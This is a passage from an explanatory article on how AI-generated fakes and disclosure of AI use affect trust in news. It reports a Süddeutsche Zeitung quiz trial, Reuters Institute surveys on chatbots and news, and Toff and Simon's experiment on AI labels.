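Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by the equivalent of one reader in fifty moving down one step on the scale. Less trusted sources lost a larger share of the trust they had, roughly as the model requires. But that pattern is weaker among the readers whose browsing the researchers could follow afterwards. For them, the falls in trust in X and TikTok were too small to distinguish from zero.

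The researchers also asked people how much they were willing to pay. Campante had wondered whether the quiz would make people more willing to pay for news they trust, but it did not change the average answer, which was about 21, presumably in euros a month.

### Visits and cancellations

The effect on later visits to the newspaper's website was more encouraging. The researchers could match about 6,000 of the participants to records of their visits, and they compared each group's visits after the quiz with its visits in the three weeks before. Over the first three days, the treatment group's daily visits rose by 2.5 percent relative to the control group's. These readers average 4.7 visits a day, so the rise amounts to about a third of a visit per person over the three days. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4.6 percent.

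The effect faded from 0.085 extra visits a day in the first five days to 0.033 on days 16 to 20. After the fifth day the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. The extra visits did not come through links on social media, and the treatment group did not read more articles about AI. They read more about politics and economics but not about sport, which fits the idea that they were looking for reliable information.

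After five months, the share of readers still subscribed was 1.2 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group, which Campante and colleagues describe as about a third less attrition. Roughly 125 people in the control group had cancelled, compared with about 90 in the treatment group, so the result depends on a difference of about 35 readers. The true difference in retention could plausibly be between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points.

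The gap in cancellations grew from 0.4 points after two months to 1.2 after five, although the extra visits had stopped within weeks. This could be a real effect, because people tend to think about cancelling only when a payment is due, and a slightly better opinion of the paper in March might lead them to keep their subscription in July. But so few people cancel that chance could also produce this pattern.

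Campante and colleagues estimate the extra subscription income at €456,000 a year. That is about what 1.2 percent of the paper's 285,000 online subscribers would bring in at €11 a month each, so they appear to have assumed that all 285,000 would take the quiz and react like the volunteers. The extra advertising income would be much smaller. They estimate 23,000 extra visits in the short run, worth $230 at $10 per thousand visits, and 3.3 million a year from the subscribers who stay, worth $33,000 a year at the same rate.

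### How far the result carries

Ninety-four percent of the participants were already subscribers, and all the participants chose to take a quiz from their own newspaper. The researchers have reported no separate results for the 1,004 non-subscribers, and none on new subscriptions. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how a trusted paper can keep its customers, but little about whether doubt brings in new ones.

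The extra visits came from heavy readers, who averaged 11.5 visits a day and made 0.26 more. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, made almost no more visits than before. But the estimate for light readers is so imprecise that it is compatible with a 20 percent rise in their visits. It is safer to conclude that they visit too seldom to add much traffic, whatever effect the quiz has on them.

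Readers with little interest in politics responded more strongly than those with a lot. Campante (2025), in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, registered the trial in advance and planned to compare subscribers with others, heavy users with light users, and people who did well on the quiz with those who did badly. The split by political interest was not among the planned comparisons, so it deserves less weight.

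The treatment group also had the harder quiz. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 6, 84 percent of them rated it 4 or higher, compared with 7 percent of the control group for theirs. Perhaps a humbling quiz on any subject would have brought people back to the site. The researchers saw no sign that people in the control group who found their quiz hard behaved differently from the rest, but there were too few of them to settle the question.

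The quiz also came from the newspaper itself. Its warning may have shown readers that the paper takes fakes seriously, which could explain their loyalty just as well as the model does. Readers who learn about fakes from a mistake in their own paper, such as an invented quotation, would probably react differently.

In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no lasting effect on concern about misinformation. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect much larger than a third of the original. The follow-up reveals little about trust because these readers gave the Süddeutsche Zeitung an average of 2.997 out of 3, which left almost no room for a difference. If concern fades, a paper would have to keep reminding its readers of the danger, and it is not known whether repeated quizzes would work as well as the first.

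A second, much larger trial could answer some of this. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes a plan to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three equal groups in September 2025. One group got an e-mail with an article that teaches readers to spot deepfake videos and includes a quiz. Another got an e-mail with a different story, and the third got none. The registry lists the trial as completed but has no results, and the researchers left it out of their July 2026 presentation.

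With 50,000 people in each group, the trial should be able to detect a difference in cancellations of about a quarter of a percentage point. But many people never open such an e-mail. If a fifth of the treatment group took the quiz and it cut their cancellations by 1.2 points, as in the first trial, the difference for the whole group would be 0.24 points, about the smallest the trial could detect.

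### Readers who do not subscribe

Most people don't pay for news, and the main evidence of what they think about AI in news comes from surveys. The Reuters Institute is a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling firm YouGov surveyed about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States in June and July 2025.

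| How the outlet makes the news | People comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with a human in the loop | 21% |
| Mostly by a human, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a human | 62% |

The last figure had risen by 4 points in a year. People minded AI less when it worked behind the scenes. Fifty-five percent were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar and 53 percent with AI translation, while 26 percent were comfortable with a realistic AI picture of an event nobody had photographed and 19 percent with an artificial presenter or author.

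These preferences favour human newsrooms, but readers can act on them only if they know which outlets use AI and which of those check its output. Only 33 percent thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The share was 57 percent among people who strongly trust the news and 19 percent among those who strongly distrust it, so people who already distrust the news are unlikely to believe a paper's promise to check. A careful outlet could still stand out to the 43 percent who expected large differences between outlets in how responsibly they use AI. Another 28 percent expected small differences.

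Some people now ask a chatbot about news they doubt. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, reports that 10 percent of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent call them their main source. Use is highest in the youngest age group, at 17 percent, compared with 5 percent in the oldest. It is also highest among people who follow the news most closely, who are also the most likely to subscribe to a newspaper.

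About a third of people who use chatbots for news, or roughly 3 percent of everyone, ask them how reliable a source is. Twenty percent of the public trust news from chatbots, while 37 percent trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots for news, 44 percent trust news from chatbots. These users may have learned from experience that the answers are good, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been the ones who started using them.

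In the model, everything except the trusted outlet gets noisier, but a chatbot that compares several sources may remove noise too. In the earlier example, if readers replaced the feed with a chatbot whose noise level was 3, the newspaper that removes nine-tenths of the added noise would get 71 percent of their reading, down from 80 percent before AI. Chatbots also repeat false claims when reliable outlets have published nothing on a subject, so their accuracy depends partly on the newspapers they compete with.

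Four percent of people across 27 countries say they always or often click through from a chatbot's news answers to the original source, a little under half of those who use chatbots for news. They are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click to verify the story or find out about the source. These are the readers a trusted outlet would hope to win, but people overstate how often they click. In the 2025 survey, 33 percent of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often followed the links, but Pew's browsing records show that Americans hardly ever do.

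### What a label costs

Outlets that use AI could tell readers so and let them judge. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, tested how people react to such disclosure. They recruited 1,483 Americans through Prolific, and each read one of three articles that the start-up HeyWire AI had generated from other outlets' reports. The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, President Biden's son. They carried the byline of an invented news organisation, Intelligent Press. Some readers were randomly assigned to see a label above the article explaining that the organisation had used AI to generate it, and some to see a list of the original reports below it.

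Readers rated the organisation's trustworthiness at an average of 5.9 out of 10 without the label and 5.5 with it. The label hardly changed their ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness.

The drop in trust was largest among people who already trusted the news most and those who knew most about how journalists work. People who distrusted the news did not react, although some publishers had hoped this group would prefer a machine to a journalist they considered biased. The label therefore reduces trust most among readers like the Süddeutsche Zeitung's subscribers.

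More than 80 percent of the participants wanted outlets to tell them when AI was involved, yet they thought less of the one that did. Toff and Simon call this the paradox of disclosure. It gives publishers a reason not to disclose their use of AI, and most of them don't. If an outlet lost 0.4 points of trust by disclosing and 4 points by getting caught hiding it, hiding would still lose less trust on average as long as the chance of getting caught was below one in ten. In the 2025 survey, 77 percent of readers used news daily, but only 19 percent saw an AI label every day.

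The AI label lowered trust mainly when the article had no list of sources. Listing sources may be a cheap remedy for an article compiled from other reports. A local paper that has AI draft an article from a reporter's notes would have to list documents and interviews instead, and Toff and Simon did not test that kind of list.

Their result may not apply to a well-known newspaper, because readers had no earlier opinion of Intelligent Press. The penalty may also be larger than 0.4 points. Nearly a fifth of the commenters who hadn't seen the label still mentioned AI, so some of the comparison group had probably guessed that AI was involved. The experiment dates from 2023, when about 40 percent of the participants thought AI wrote news articles worse than people do and 11 percent thought it wrote them better. AI systems write much better now, and readers' opinions may have changed.

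Labels can also mislead readers into rejecting true headlines. Toff and Simon cite an experiment by Chiara Longoni and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject headlines labelled as written by AI than those labelled as written by people, whether the headlines were true or false.
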